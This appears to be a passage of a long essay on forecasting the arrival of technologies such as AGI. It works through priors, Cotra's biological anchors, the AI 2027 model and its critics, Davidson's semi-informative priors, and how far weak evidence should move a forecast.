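In the running case, a government could write one scenario in which the technology appears next year and another in which it still hasn't appeared after 50 years, and check its plans against both. RAND later developed this idea into robust decision-making, a search for plans that do tolerably well in many scenarios. But if preparing for an early arrival is expensive, the government will want to know whether the chance of one is nearer 1% or 20%, and it can't learn that from the scenarios alone.

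### Weights on rival hypotheses

To get a probability, the forecaster needs to estimate how likely each account is and how likely success would be if it were true. Suppose she studies the technology in the running case and finds three accounts of what it still lacks. If researchers only need to scale up a process that already works in the laboratory, she gives them a 60% chance of success within ten years. If they need a material that nobody has made, the chance is 15%, and if there is a gap in the basic science, it is 1%. She gives the first account a weight of 0.2 and the other two weights of 0.4 each.

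$$0.2\times60\%+0.4\times15\%+0.4\times1\%=18\%$$

Two-thirds of the answer comes from the hypothesis she thinks least likely. If she lowers its weight to 0.1 and raises the others to 0.45 each, the answer falls to 13%.

Her engineering knowledge went into the 60%, the 15% and the 1%, but she still needs a prior over the hypotheses to weight them. If she weights the three hypotheses equally, the overall probability is 25%. If she then notices that the gap in the science could be either of two gaps, and weights all four hypotheses equally, it falls to 19%. Indifference again gives an answer that depends on how she divides the possibilities. She could instead use a reference class, by asking how often researchers who believed that only scaling up remained turned out to be right.

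We can also update the weights on evidence, like any prior. Ten more years of failure would have a probability of 40% if only scaling up remained and 99% if the science had a gap. After those ten years, Bayes' rule would lower the weight on the scaling-up scenario from 0.2 to about 0.1.

A forecaster who uses a causal model therefore still needs a prior, but evidence about the model's hypotheses is easier to find than evidence about dates. A laboratory can test whether the process scales up, and the result may greatly change the weights on the hypotheses, while no experiment bears directly on whether the technology will appear in year 75 or year 300.

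### From brains to dates

The best-known mixture of this kind is in *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020) by Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds research on AI risks. The report estimates when transformative AI will appear, meaning AI with an effect on the world at least as great as that of the Industrial Revolution. Cotra described her numbers as "very much in flux". Her method assumes that computing power limits progress in AI more than anything else does, so she asked when a developer could afford enough computation to train a transformative model.

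Nobody knew how much computation would be enough, but the human brain shows that general intelligence is possible, so Cotra looked for ways to count how much went into producing it. Epoch AI's guide to her report gives the resulting "anchors" in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation.

| Anchor | What it takes from biology | Median requirement in FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Computation in one brain from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
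| Neural network, short horizon | The brain's processing power; feedback within 17 minutes | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | The brain's processing power; as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | The brain's processing power; feedback within 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | The brain's processing power; feedback within 32 years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
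| Evolution | Computation in all nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these | All the anchors are far too low | – | 10% |

The horizon is roughly how much experience a system needs before anyone can tell whether a small change has made it better or worse. Training takes much more computation when the horizon is long, and Cotra considered the horizon her largest source of uncertainty. For the evolution anchor, she assumed about 10²¹ creatures alive at any time, each with the computing power of a nematode worm. She raised the lifetime anchor about tenfold from the raw count, partly because things people build are usually less efficient than their natural counterparts.

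Each requirement applies to the methods of 2020. To turn it into a date, Cotra projected three trends. Every two to three years, better algorithms would halve the computation needed, up to a limit. The price of computation would halve about every two and a half years. After a rapid rise to 2025, spending on the largest training run would double every two years until it reached 1% of the largest country's economic output. If algorithms also take two and a half years per halving, the gap between the computation required and the computation a developer can afford shrinks by 1.3 doublings a year. A requirement a million times what a developer can afford is 20 doublings away, so closing the gap takes about 15 years. Once spending has reached its ceiling, closing a gap of the same size takes 25 years.

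An anchor's median covers a wide spread of possible requirements. For each year, Cotra worked out the probability under each anchor that the requirement had become affordable, then multiplied by the anchor's weight and added up:

$$P(\text{affordable by year }y)=\sum_i w_i\,P(\text{requirement}_i\le\text{budget in year }y)$$

The sum came to about 8% before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. The median was 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision.

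### Bounds and predictions

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher known for warning that AI could destroy humanity, attacked this kind of forecast in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), a dialogue with partly imaginary opponents. One of them is the roboticist Hans Moravec, who estimated in 1988 that a brain performs ten trillion operations a second. Moravec predicted that supercomputers would reach that speed by about 2010 and that human-level AI would arrive at around the same time. Supercomputers reached that speed in 2008, but human-level AI did not arrive then.

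Yudkowsky thinks the date of AGI depends on how much computing power people have, how much they know about building minds, and how much computing power they need at a given level of knowledge. Only the first follows a trend that can be graphed, and not knowing either of the others is enough to ruin the forecast. He thinks brains and machines use computation as differently as they use energy, and nobody concludes that AGI will arrive when computers can draw the 20 or so watts that a brain runs on. He also points to "Platt's law", a half-joking rule that forecasts always put AI 30 years away, as Cotra's median did.

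Cotra had allowed for growing knowledge by assuming that better algorithms would steadily halve the computing power needed. Yudkowsky does not find a steady halving believable because, projected backwards, it implies that a program using the methods of 2006 could have played professional-level Go with only 8 to 16 times the computing power of AlphaGo, the program that beat a world champion in 2016.

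Yudkowsky also claims that her estimate was predictably too high, since researchers keep looking for methods that need less computation. His imaginary opponent replies that a calculation can't be both irrelevant to the date and an overestimate of it. Yudkowsky partly accepts this and separates the two claims. He thinks one can learn very little about the date from the calculation, and he expects an earlier date for other reasons. He rarely gives numbers, though Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* mentions a not entirely serious bet at even odds on 2030.

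Holden Karnofsky, who then helped to run Open Philanthropy, replied that the report was most useful as a soft upper limit on the wait for transformative AI. Cotra had estimated the cost of one expensive route, and by the time a developer can afford that route, someone will probably have taken it or found a cheaper one. Cotra made this point herself, but she treated her median as a central guess because other obstacles, such as regulation or a lack of suitable data, could cause delays. In his blog post *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky calls her method the best available but admits that it has much less history behind it than climate modelling.

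A bound of this kind is valid only if the expensive route would work, and Yudkowsky and Karnofsky disagreed about whether it would. Yudkowsky suspected that simply enlarging GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, would stop producing improvements at about the level of its successor. Karnofsky thought that something close to GPT-3's design would be a strong contender, given enough computation and decades of further work.

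Karnofsky responded to Platt's law by saying that his own median was 40 years away, not 30, and that Moravec had done rather well. If transformative AI comes by 2060, Moravec's 1988 forecast of 2010 to 2020 was a much better guide than the common view that no such technology was in sight.

Six years after the report, Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) traced most of the report's error to one input. Cotra had assumed that better algorithms would make computation about 30% more effective each year, but Epoch AI later measured about 200%. She had relied mainly on one study of image classifiers, and had told readers that this was the part she had researched least. Smaller errors in the same direction added to the gap, and effective computation grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the expected 3.6-fold. When John Crox put the measured rates into a version of the model that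 Davidson had published in 2023, its median moved from 2043 to 2030.

The biological anchors attracted much of the criticism, but they mattered little. Keeping only the anchor based on the brain with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the result, because the higher and lower anchors roughly cancel out. This is a serious problem for Yudkowsky's claim that the calculation was worthless, and the change of methods he expected has not happened either, in Astral Codex Ten's judgement. But the input that failed measures the growth of knowledge, one of the quantities he said nobody could graph. Cotra had spread her probability over thirteen orders of magnitude of computation but used single values for important rates of change. Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher, had warned that this made the model overconfident.

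### A story with a model behind it

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Kokotajlo, published *AI 2027*, a story in which a fictional company, OpenBrain, automates its programming and then its research, and builds superhuman AI before the end of 2027. Eli Lifland, one of its writers, says in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that they wanted the story to be as plausible as its level of detail allowed. Detail makes a story less likely to be true, but it gives people specific hypotheses to examine. The story's pace roughly matched Kokotajlo's median forecast when they began writing.

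The story was based on a model of when AI would become a "superhuman coder", able to do the work of the best programmers faster and more cheaply. One part of the model extrapolated the length of the programming tasks that AI systems could complete. The blogger and computational physicist titotal (2025) criticized the model at length in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. titotal described it as a fairly simple program of about 300 lines but did not object to its simplicity. The main objection was to an option for "superexponential" growth, in which each doubling of task length takes less time than the one before.

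In the original version, each doubling took 10% less time. If the first takes five months, the next takes four and a half, and even an infinite number of doublings takes only

$$\frac{5}{1-0.9}=50\text{ months}$$

This curve reaches the task length a superhuman coder needs to handle within 50 months, whatever that length is and whatever length today's systems can manage. The result therefore depends mostly on the assumed shape of the curve, and titotal found the arguments for that shape weak. *The practical value of flawed models*, a largely admiring reply, reports that its writer had already set the probability of superexponential growth to about zero when trying out the program.

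Lifland had released a revised model shortly before the critique appeared, which titotal said fixed some problems but left most of them. In his response, Lifland called the model imperfect but the "least bad" one he knew of, and argued that publishing it let people like titotal find its faults. That July, after corrections to the model, he moved his median for AGI from 2031 to 2033. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* partly supports Lifland and finds that titotal sometimes demands too close a fit to past data. titotal's larger worry was that people were basing life decisions on a toy model, and some readers asked which better model they should use instead.

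Lifland's defence is a reasonable case for publishing a model, but even the best available model can deserve little weight. The AI Futures Project has since acknowledged that people disagree strongly about superexponential growth and that assumptions about it can vastly change the predictions. In 2026 it added two other methods, which extrapolate AI companies' revenue and how much AI speeds up their programmers.

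The programming method extrapolates from how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo estimates that AI already doubles their speed, and that the excess over normal speed doubles every five months. He puts the milestone, an AI that a company would rather keep than its human programmers, at a speed-up of 20 times. The excess must therefore grow from 1 to 19 times normal speed, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. If the present speed-up is only 1.04, his rough lower bound, the excess must grow 475-fold, which takes 44 months.

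Each forecaster on the project takes a weighted average of the three methods' results. The methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo slightly more confident. The agreement would be stronger evidence if different people had produced the estimates, but the same few forecasters chose the inputs for all three methods, and they admit that they may have unconsciously leaned towards dates they already believed. Their forecasts also assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, so readers need to account separately for the chance that a government slows it down.

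### One path among many

In the scenario *AI 2027*, superhuman AI arrives in 2027. Kokotajlo's own distribution, which Ord uses in his essay for Forethought, has its median in 2030 and an 80% interval that starts in 2027, so he gave only about a one-in-ten chance to dates as early as the scenario's. Some newspapers nevertheless reported the scenario as a prediction that superhuman AI would arrive in 2027.

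Divided by American presidential terms, the distribution puts 28% of the probability in the current term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that and 24% later. Anyone writing a single scenario has to choose one of these, along with which companies lead, how governments react and who steals what from whom, and each choice makes the whole scenario less probable. If each of ten steps has a 90% chance given the ones before it, the chance that all ten happen is 35%. The scenario may still be useful as a standard for measuring events. Kokotajlo uses it that way, and estimates that progress has run at about three-quarters of the scenario's pace.

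### Why detail persuades

Readers don't usually judge a story less probable when it has more detail. In a 1983 paper, Kahneman and his fellow psychologist Amos Tversky described Linda, a single, outspoken and very bright 31-year-old who, as a student, had cared deeply about discrimination and social justice. They asked 142 students whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller, or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so the second can't be more probable, but 85% of the students chose it. Tversky and Kahneman called this error the conjunction fallacy.

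They found the same error among professionals. At a forecasting congress in Istanbul in 1982, they asked one group of participants for the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. They asked another group for the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the same suspension would follow. The geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together. The invasion made the suspension easier to imagine by giving a reason for it, and stories about new technologies contain many such reasons.

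Asking for counts instead of percentages makes people less likely to judge a subset larger than the group that contains it. When Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one, 65% gave the second group the higher figure. When they asked how many of 100 men fell into each group, only 25% did. A forecaster can do something similar by imagining 100 searches like the one she is forecasting and estimating how many succeed within ten years by any route, before she reads or writes a story about one of them.

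### Scenarios that nobody listed

A mixture can also go wrong by omitting possibilities. Because the weights add up to 1, any route the forecaster hasn't listed gets a weight of zero, even though she never decided that it was impossible. In the running case, her 18% leaves out any chance that someone builds the technology without the new material, the missing science or a scaled-up version of the old process. It also leaves out any unknown obstacle.

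People rarely notice what a causal model leaves out. In 1978 the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed students a diagram of the reasons a car might fail to start, and asked them to divide the failures among the branches. Students who saw the full diagram put 8% of failures under "all other problems". Another group saw a diagram without several major branches, including faults in the starting and ignition systems. Judging by the first group's answers, the second group should have put 47% under "all other problems", but they put only 14% there.

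In technology forecasts, the missing scenarios may mostly be late ones, because it is much easier to write a scenario about AI in 2028, with today's companies and methods, than about AI in 2045. Ord notes that nine years before his essay there were no large language models. Someone who weights only the scenarios she can write may therefore put too much probability on the near future. On the other hand, the unlisted routes may need less computation than the listed ones. Cotra reserved 10% for the possibility that all her anchors were too low and nothing for the possibility that they were all too high, though she warned that the model would underestimate the chance of success in the long run, because researchers would probably find other paths.

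The usual remedy is to add a hypothesis called "something else" and give it a forecast from outside the model. In the running case, the forecaster could use the 2.6% that follows from a first-trial probability of 1/300. Giving this hypothesis a weight of 0.1 lowers her answer from 18% to 17%, and a weight of 0.4 lowers it to 12%. The experiment with the car suggests that most people would choose too small a weight, and they can't tell from a list of hypotheses how much it leaves out.

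The AI Futures forecasters make a similar correction by hand. Brendan Halstead's results from the model gave a 70% chance that AI would reach the programming milestone by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He lowered these to 60% and 80%, partly to allow for unknown unknowns. Lifland had made the same kind of correction to the model behind *AI 2027*, moving its median date for a superhuman coder from the end of 2028 to 2030. He now thinks the later date looks more accurate.

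## What years without success show

People who doubt that a technology will come soon often argue that researchers have tried and failed for 70 years, so they are unlikely to succeed in the next ten. The strength of this argument depends on what the forecaster expected before the research began.

With one virtual success, 70 failures lower a first-trial probability of 1/*N* to 1/(*N* + 70). Laplace's 1/2 falls to 1/72, a 36-fold drop, while a starting point of 1/300 falls to 1/370, a drop of less than a fifth.

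| First-trial probability | Chance for the next year after 70 failures | Chance within 10 years, judged at the start | Chance within 10 years, after 70 failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1/72 | 91% | 12.3% |
| 1/100 | 1/170 | 9.2% | 5.6% |
| 1/300 | 1/370 | 3.2% | 2.6% |
| 1/1,000 | 1/1,070 | 1.0% | 0.9% |

A forecaster who starts with a 1/300 chance of success in the first year expects 70 straight years of failure with 81% probability, so she learns little when they happen.

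Davidson concludes that failure limits high forecasts but cannot by itself produce very low ones. In the running case, his formula with one virtual success never gives more than 12.5% for the next ten years, however optimistic the forecaster was at first. To reach 1%, she needs a first-trial probability of about 1/920, which would have given a forecast of 1.1% at the start. The 70 failures therefore lowered her forecast by less than a tenth of a percentage point. For AGI, Davidson puts the lowest forecast that failure alone can support at roughly 5% by 2036. Someone with a much lower forecast must have expected, before anyone began, that AGI would probably take hundreds or thousands of years.

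The conclusion depends on the number of virtual successes. With 0.1 virtual successes, 50 failures reduce a first-trial probability of 1/100 to 1/600, while with ten they reduce it only to 1/105. Davidson finds both updates unreasonable for AGI. The larger update would suit someone who initially thought the technology would be either very easy or very hard. In the running case, that person's ten-year forecast would have fallen from 7% to 1.2%, and she could fairly cite the 70 years without success as her reason.

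### When to start counting

The 70-year search in the running case is a stipulation, but with a real technology someone has to decide when the search began. Davidson looks for a start date where failures before it are a poor guide to the chance of success after it. For AGI he mostly uses 1956, but he also tries 2000, roughly when computing power comparable to the brain's became affordable, and 1650, when philosophers began representing rational thought in symbols. One could even argue for 5000 BC, since people have always tried to automate parts of their work and AGI would automate all of it.

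The table gives his chance of AGI by 2036, as seen from 2020, for three first-trial probabilities.

| Counting starts in | 1/100 | 1/300 | 1/1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 12% | 4.8% | 1.5% |
| 1956 | 8.9% | 4.2% | 1.5% |
| 1650 | 3.3% | 2.3% | 1.2% |
| 5000 BC | 0.22% | 0.22% | 0.20% |
| 5000 BC, with ancient years down-weighted | 4.0–5.0% | 2.7–3.1% | 1.2–1.3% |

The figures near 0.2% are so low mainly because they count a year in the Bronze Age as just as good an opportunity to build AGI as 1990. Davidson corrects this by weighting each year by the world's population, by world economic growth, or by the growth of French income per head, which he uses as a rough measure of technological progress in the leading countries. The roughly 7,000 years before 1956 then count as between 139 and 220 modern years, and the lack of success in them lowers the forecast much less.

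A later start date raises the forecast because it discards failures. This is reasonable if the early researchers lacked something essential. Suppose that researchers in the running case got the necessary instruments only 20 years ago. With a first-trial probability of 1/100, the ten-year forecast rises from 5.6% to 7.8%, and with 1/300 it rises from 2.6% to 3.0%. But a forecaster can protect almost any optimistic view this way, by claiming after each decade without success that serious work has only just begun. She should be able to say what changed at the date she picks, and why it mattered more than earlier changes that people also thought decisive.

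### Years, research and computing power

A technology is less likely to appear in a year when ten people work on it than in a year when ten thousand do. If effort has grown, people did very little work on it in most of the 70 years, and they may do more in the next ten than in all the years before.

The choice of unit can change a forecast enormously. Gott's formula gives the running case 12.5% when the forecaster counts years. Suppose she counts total effort instead, and that this total grows by 11% a year. In ten years it will be 1.11¹⁰, or 2.8, times what it is now, so the chance that the search succeeds in that time is

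$$1-\frac{1}{1.11^{10}}=65\%$$

The 70 years no longer appear in the calculation. The probability would be the same 65% after 7 or 700 years of searching, provided that total effort had grown at the same rate. If the next ten years bring no success, the forecaster will again say 65% for the ten years after that, and so on for as long as the growth continues. Davidson rejects a similar method, which treats each year of one researcher's work as a trial, partly for this reason. Under that method, the forecast for the next year would be as high as ever even after a thousand years of growing effort without success.

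He prefers to treat each 1% increase in the total research done so far as one trial. The idea comes from Charles Jones's economic model of research, in which new discoveries get harder to make as a field advances, or at least do not get easier too quickly. In that model, doubling accumulated work from 100 years to 200 improves the technology by the same factor as doubling it from 10,000 to 20,000. If total research grows by a constant percentage each year, every calendar year contains the same number of trials.

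Davidson sets the first-trial probability using the growth rate of an ordinary field, which he takes to be 4.3% a year, the average growth in the effective number of American researchers between 1930 and 2014. For AI he uses 11%, based mainly on the number of published papers. A year of AI research therefore contains about two and a half times as many trials as a year of research in an ordinary field. The higher trial count multiplies both past failures and future opportunities, but from a starting point of 1/300 the opportunities matter more. If effort in the running example also grew by 11% a year, the ten-year forecast would rise from 2.6% to about 5%.

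Davidson then tries using computing power, counting each 1% increase in the largest amount of computation used to develop a single AI system as a trial. This requires a way to convert between research and computation. OpenAI had found that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given score on an image-recognition test 44-fold in seven years. That is about five and a half halvings, and total research roughly doubled over the same period, so he treats one doubling of research as equivalent to about five doublings of computation. He averages the result with others based on biological estimates like Cotra's.

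| What counts as a trial | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1.5% | 4% | 9% |
| A 1% increase in total research | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| A 1% increase in the largest computation | 2% | 15% | 25% |

These percentages are chances of AGI by 2036. Epoch AI's guide wrongly gives the 4% as the first-trial probability, which is 1/300. The 15% is partly due to a late start, since half the weight is on methods that count only recent trials. It falls to 13% when Davidson varies his other inputs.

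The figures for computation also depend on a forecast of computing growth that is now dated. The largest system in September 2020 was GPT-3, which took about 3 × 10²³ operations and around $4.6 million to train. Davidson assumed that a dollar would buy 100 times as much computation by 2036, and that the most expensive training run would then cost $100 million, $1 billion or $100 billion. These assumptions imply that the computation used in the largest run grows by a factor of 1.6, 1.9 or 2.5 a year, respectively.

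Growth seems to have been faster than any of these. Astral Codex Ten reported that effective computation grew 10.7-fold a year. Better algorithms account for roughly a factor of three, which leaves about 3.6-fold for the computation itself. At that pace, the largest run would reach the lowest of his three levels for 2036 by about 2026, and the middle one two years later.

So his 2020 forecast should have been higher, but a forecast made now need not be. A forecaster who thinks that AGI has not arrived must count the growth in computation since 2020 as about 770 more failed trials, on top of some 4,100 before. The important question for her is how much longer computation can grow so quickly, and the past failures don't help answer it.

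Growth in research will also slow eventually, so each 1% increase will take longer. In one of Davidson's calculations, the number of AI researchers grows by 12.9% a year until 2100 and then stays constant. Compared with counting years, this lowers the chance that AGI takes more than 150 years of effort from 67% to 40%. But the chance that it takes more than 1,200 years rises from 20% to 34%, because a field that has stopped growing gets few new trials.

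### Hazards that fall and hazards that rise

Laplace's rule and its relatives assume that the true chance of success per trial never changes, but the forecaster's estimate of it falls with every failure because each failure is evidence that the chance is low. Davidson gives the example of a red button whose behaviour depends on an earlier coin toss. If the coin landed heads, each press has an 80% chance of making a popping sound. If it landed tails, the chance is 1%. For someone who doesn't know how the coin landed, the chance of a pop on the first press is 40.5%. If that press is silent, the button hasn't changed, but heads is now much less likely, so the estimate for the second press falls to 14%. After five silent presses, it is about 1%.

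Now suppose that a technology needs two steps in a fixed order. Researchers have a 5% chance each year of completing the step they are on, and they can complete at most one step a year, so they cannot finish in the first year. After ten years without the finished technology, the chance that they finish it in the next year is 1.7%. After 70 years it is 3.9%, because by then they have probably completed the first step. In this case, each year without success raises the chance of success in the next year, though that chance never exceeds 5%.

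Forecasters usually face both effects because they know neither how many steps there are nor how hard each one is. The hazard they estimate therefore rises at first and falls later. Davidson built a "conjunctive" model of this kind, in which AGI requires several independent tasks, in any order, each with its own unknown chance of success. To isolate the effect of the curve's shape, he kept the chance of AGI within the first 100 years the same as in the one-task model.

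| First-trial probability with one task | One task | Two tasks | 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/50 | 12% | 14% | 15% |
| 1/300 | 4.2% | 5.4% | 6.9% |
| 1/1,000 | 1.5% | 2.1% | 2.9% |

The chance of AGI by 2036 rises slightly as the number of tasks grows, because the model shifts probability from the first decades, when nobody could have finished, to later ones. A forecaster who thinks 100 tasks are harder than one would also need to lower the 100-year chance, which could cancel the increase.

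The result also depends on her knowing only that at least one task remains. If she knows that several do, the years without success are much stronger evidence against early success. Davidson applies Laplace's rule separately to each unsolved task and gets a 20% chance of AGI by 2036 with one task left, 4% with two and 0.8% with three. The chances by 2120 are 61%, 37% and 22%, so extra tasks reduce the chance of early success proportionally more.

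This is probably the best way to turn 70 years of failure into a low forecast for the next ten, but it needs two assumptions that the record alone does not establish. The first is that the tasks are separate and all unsolved, which takes knowledge of the field to judge. The second is that progress on one task has no bearing on the rest. Davidson points out how extreme the second assumption is. If researchers had completed 997 of 1,000 tasks, those successes would still not change the model's estimates for the last three.

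### The chance that it never works

All of these models imply that success comes eventually if the effort continues. A forecaster who thinks the technology may be impossible can start by assigning some probability to "never". Each failed year then raises that probability, because failure is certain if the technology is impossible and only likely if it is possible.

Here is the running case with an initial weight of 20% on "never".

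| First-trial probability, if success is possible | Weight on "never" after 70 failures | Chance within the next 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 95% | 0.7% |
| 1/100 | 30% | 3.9% |
| 1/300 | 24% | 2.0% |
| 1/1,000 | 21% | 0.7% |

The forecaster who expected the quickest success now gives the lowest forecast, tied with the one who expected a thousand-year wait. The first forecaster thought the technology would come almost at once if it was possible at all, so she takes its absence as near proof that it's impossible.

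Repeated failure can therefore produce a very low forecast with a prior of this shape. Davidson found a milder version of this effect for AGI, where a first-trial probability of 1/10 raised the weight on "never" from 20% to 67% by 2020. He thought this implausible and took it as a strong reason to keep the first-trial probability below 1/20. That seems right for AGI, which few people with research experience would expect in the first decade. His reasoning is less convincing for something like telepathy. If people could read minds, careful experiments would probably have shown it early on, so decades of negative results are a good reason to stop expecting a positive one.

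The British scientist J. B. S. Haldane worked out a rule for this situation in 1932. Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau (2023), in *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession*, explain that he wanted to fix a defect in Laplace's rule, which gives every general law a probability of zero. One of their examples is Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Computers have confirmed it up to 4 × 10¹⁸, but someone using Laplace's rule would still be certain that it fails somewhere.

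Haldane gave the law a probability of 1/2 at the start and spread the other half evenly over all possible rates, as Laplace did. After *n* confirmations and no exceptions, the probability that the law always holds is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). This is the fraction that Laplace's rule gives for the next case alone. The probability that the next case is an exception becomes

$$\frac{1}{n+2}\times\frac{1}{n+2}$$

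where one factor is the remaining chance that the law is false and the other is Laplace's estimate of an exception if it is.

To apply this to a search, let the law be "every year fails". After 70 failures, the probability of "never" is 71/72, or 98.6%. The chance of success next year is 1 in 5,184, and the chance within ten years is 0.17%, compared with 12.3% under Laplace's rule. If the initial weight on the law is *w* instead of 1/2, the chance of an exception in the next case is

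$$\frac{1-w}{(n+2)(nw+1)}$$

(Haldane's own paper has 1 in place of 1 − *w*, which Wagenmakers and colleagues presume is a misprint.) Even a weight of 1% lowers the chance for next year from 1.4% to 0.8%.

Haldane's rule suits scientific laws better than inventions. Every technology now in use failed at every attempt until it first worked, so a forecaster applying this rule to a long search would have been most confident that it would never succeed just before it did. The 98.6% also comes more from Laplace's uniform spread than from Haldane's even odds on "never". If she keeps the even odds but replaces the uniform spread with a first-trial probability of 1/300, 70 failures raise the probability of "never" from 50% to only 55%, and her ten-year forecast is 1.2%.

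### Davidson's estimate of 2021

For his overall estimate, Davidson gave initial weights of 30% each to counting years, research and computing power, and 10% to AGI being impossible. He then adjusted the weights to account for AGI not having been developed by 2020. This gave an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 and a 20% chance by 2100.

He based his low estimate, 1% by 2036, on a first-trial probability of 1/1,000 and a 20% weight on the technology being impossible, and he left out computing power. For his high estimate, 18%, he used a first-trial probability of 1/100 and started most of the counting in 2000. He considered both estimates quite extreme because he had combined several cautious choices in the first and several bold ones in the second.

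The 8% is now mainly of historical interest. It is the probability someone should have given in 2021 if she had been in isolation since 1956 and knew only how much effort had gone into AI and that AGI had not arrived. Davidson left out evidence of what AI systems could do because people disagree about how far the field has come.

He did offer a crude correction for readers who were sure that AGI was at least five years away. They could count the years to 2025 as failures, which reduced his 8% to 4.6%, mostly by removing five of the 16 years in which AGI could arrive. He suggested that a reader with a prior of, say, 5% should ask whether everything else known about AI points to a higher figure, a lower one, or neither.

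## How far weak evidence should move the forecast

Davidson leaves readers to decide how much everything else they know should change his figure. Two people with different priors will reach nearly the same forecast if they see enough of the same evidence, so people who find arguments about priors tedious often say that this step determines the forecast. In the running example, however, it takes a lot of evidence to bring the two forecasts that close.

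One forecaster starts at 2.6%, the ten-year chance that follows from a first-trial probability of 1/300, and another starts at Gott's 12.5%. Both see the same signs that the technology is near and agree on the likelihood ratio.

| Likelihood ratio | Starting from 2.6% | Starting from 12.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5% | 22% |
| 10 | 21% | 59% |
| 100 | 73% | 93% |
| 1,000 | 96% | 99% |

The two forecasters began 10 percentage points apart. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 10 leaves them 38 points apart, with the second now thinking success more likely than not and the first thinking it about four to one against. A ratio of 100 still leaves a gap of 20 points. To reach 50%, the first forecaster needs a ratio of about 37 and the second needs 7. So the prior can matter more after some evidence has come in than before.

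### Judging a likelihood ratio

When a forecaster judges a likelihood ratio, she can easily neglect half of it, the probability of seeing the sign if the technology weren't coming within ten years.

A laboratory builds a working prototype of one component, and a forecaster looks at 100 earlier searches to see how much this should move her estimate. She finds that such a prototype had appeared in 12 of the 20 searches that succeeded within the following ten years (60%), and in 16 of the 80 that didn't (20%), which gives a likelihood ratio of 3. If prototypes had appeared in half of the searches that didn't succeed in that time, the ratio could not have been above 2, even if they had appeared in all of those that did.

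A forecaster often has only someone's word that a sign of progress occurred. Suppose a breakthrough has a 50% chance of happening if the technology is near and a 5% chance if it isn't, a likelihood ratio of 10. Companies announce 80% of real breakthroughs, but when there has been none, there is a 20% chance that they announce one anyway. The probability of an announcement is then 50% if the technology is near and 23% if it isn't, so the announcement's likelihood ratio is only about 2.2. No announcement from these companies can have a ratio above 4, because they are four times as likely to announce a breakthrough when one has happened as when none has.

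The ten-year limit also weakens evidence. A sign that usually appears a decade or two before a technology is as consistent with arrival in year 15 as in year 8. Suppose such a sign is 100 times as probable if the technology arrives within 20 years as if it arrives later or never. The forecaster who started at 2.6% now puts the probability of arrival at 84% within 20 years but only 43% within ten, far below the 73% in the table.

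### Signs with a common cause

Suppose a laboratory reports a breakthrough, investors put more money into the field, and experts bring their forecasts forward. A forecaster thinks each of these signs, taken alone, is five times as likely if the technology is near as if it is not. Multiplying the three ratios gives 125.

This is only correct if the signs are independent once we know whether the technology is near. The general rule for two signs is

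$$\text{ratio for }A\text{ and }B=\text{ratio for }A\times\text{ratio for }B\text{ given }A$$

If the investors and experts were only reacting to the laboratory's report, they would have reacted the same way whether the report was a true sign or a false alarm, so their ratios, given the report, are 1. If they also knew a little that the report left out, their ratios might be 1.6 and 1.25.

| How the three signs are related | Combined ratio | From 2.6% | From 12.5% |
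|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 125 | 77% | 95% |
| Later signs add a little | 10 | 21% | 59% |
| Later signs only repeat the first | 5 | 12% | 42% |

This mistake can harm a forecast more than a poor prior can. It leads the forecaster to treat weak evidence as strong, and she may not notice because each of her separate judgements was reasonable.

### Precursors, money and experts

A precursor is an achievement that people expect to come before the technology. Its value as evidence depends on whether it can be reached by a route that doesn't lead to the technology. Some AI researchers once expected that a machine would need something close to general intelligence to beat the world chess champion. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue did it largely by searching about 200 million positions a second, and general intelligence did not follow. The reactor that Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942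 was a better precursor of the atomic bomb, because the plutonium for one of the two bomb designs had to come from reactors.

Investment pays for more research, and it is also evidence of what investors believe. A forecaster who counts each 1% increase in total research as a trial has already allowed for the extra research, so she should update only on what the investors know and she doesn't. She may learn little from the investment, because an investor who sees a 10% chance of getting 30 times her money back will fund a project that she expects to fail. Private fusion companies had raised nearly $10 billion by mid-2025, but their investors may still have thought failure more likely than success.

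An expert's forecast is evidence only to the extent that she would have said something different if the technology were further away. An expert who has said "20 years" throughout her career tells us nothing by saying it again. An expert who changes her mind is more informative, unless all the experts changed their minds after looking at the same graph.

Even people who work directly on a technology can give weak evidence about its effects. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), a Spanish-language news report, describes informal polls in which Anthropic's employees estimated that its latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, treated the answers as very weak evidence. The employees had put little effort into their estimates, and speeding up individual workers does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

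### Fusion and its known thresholds

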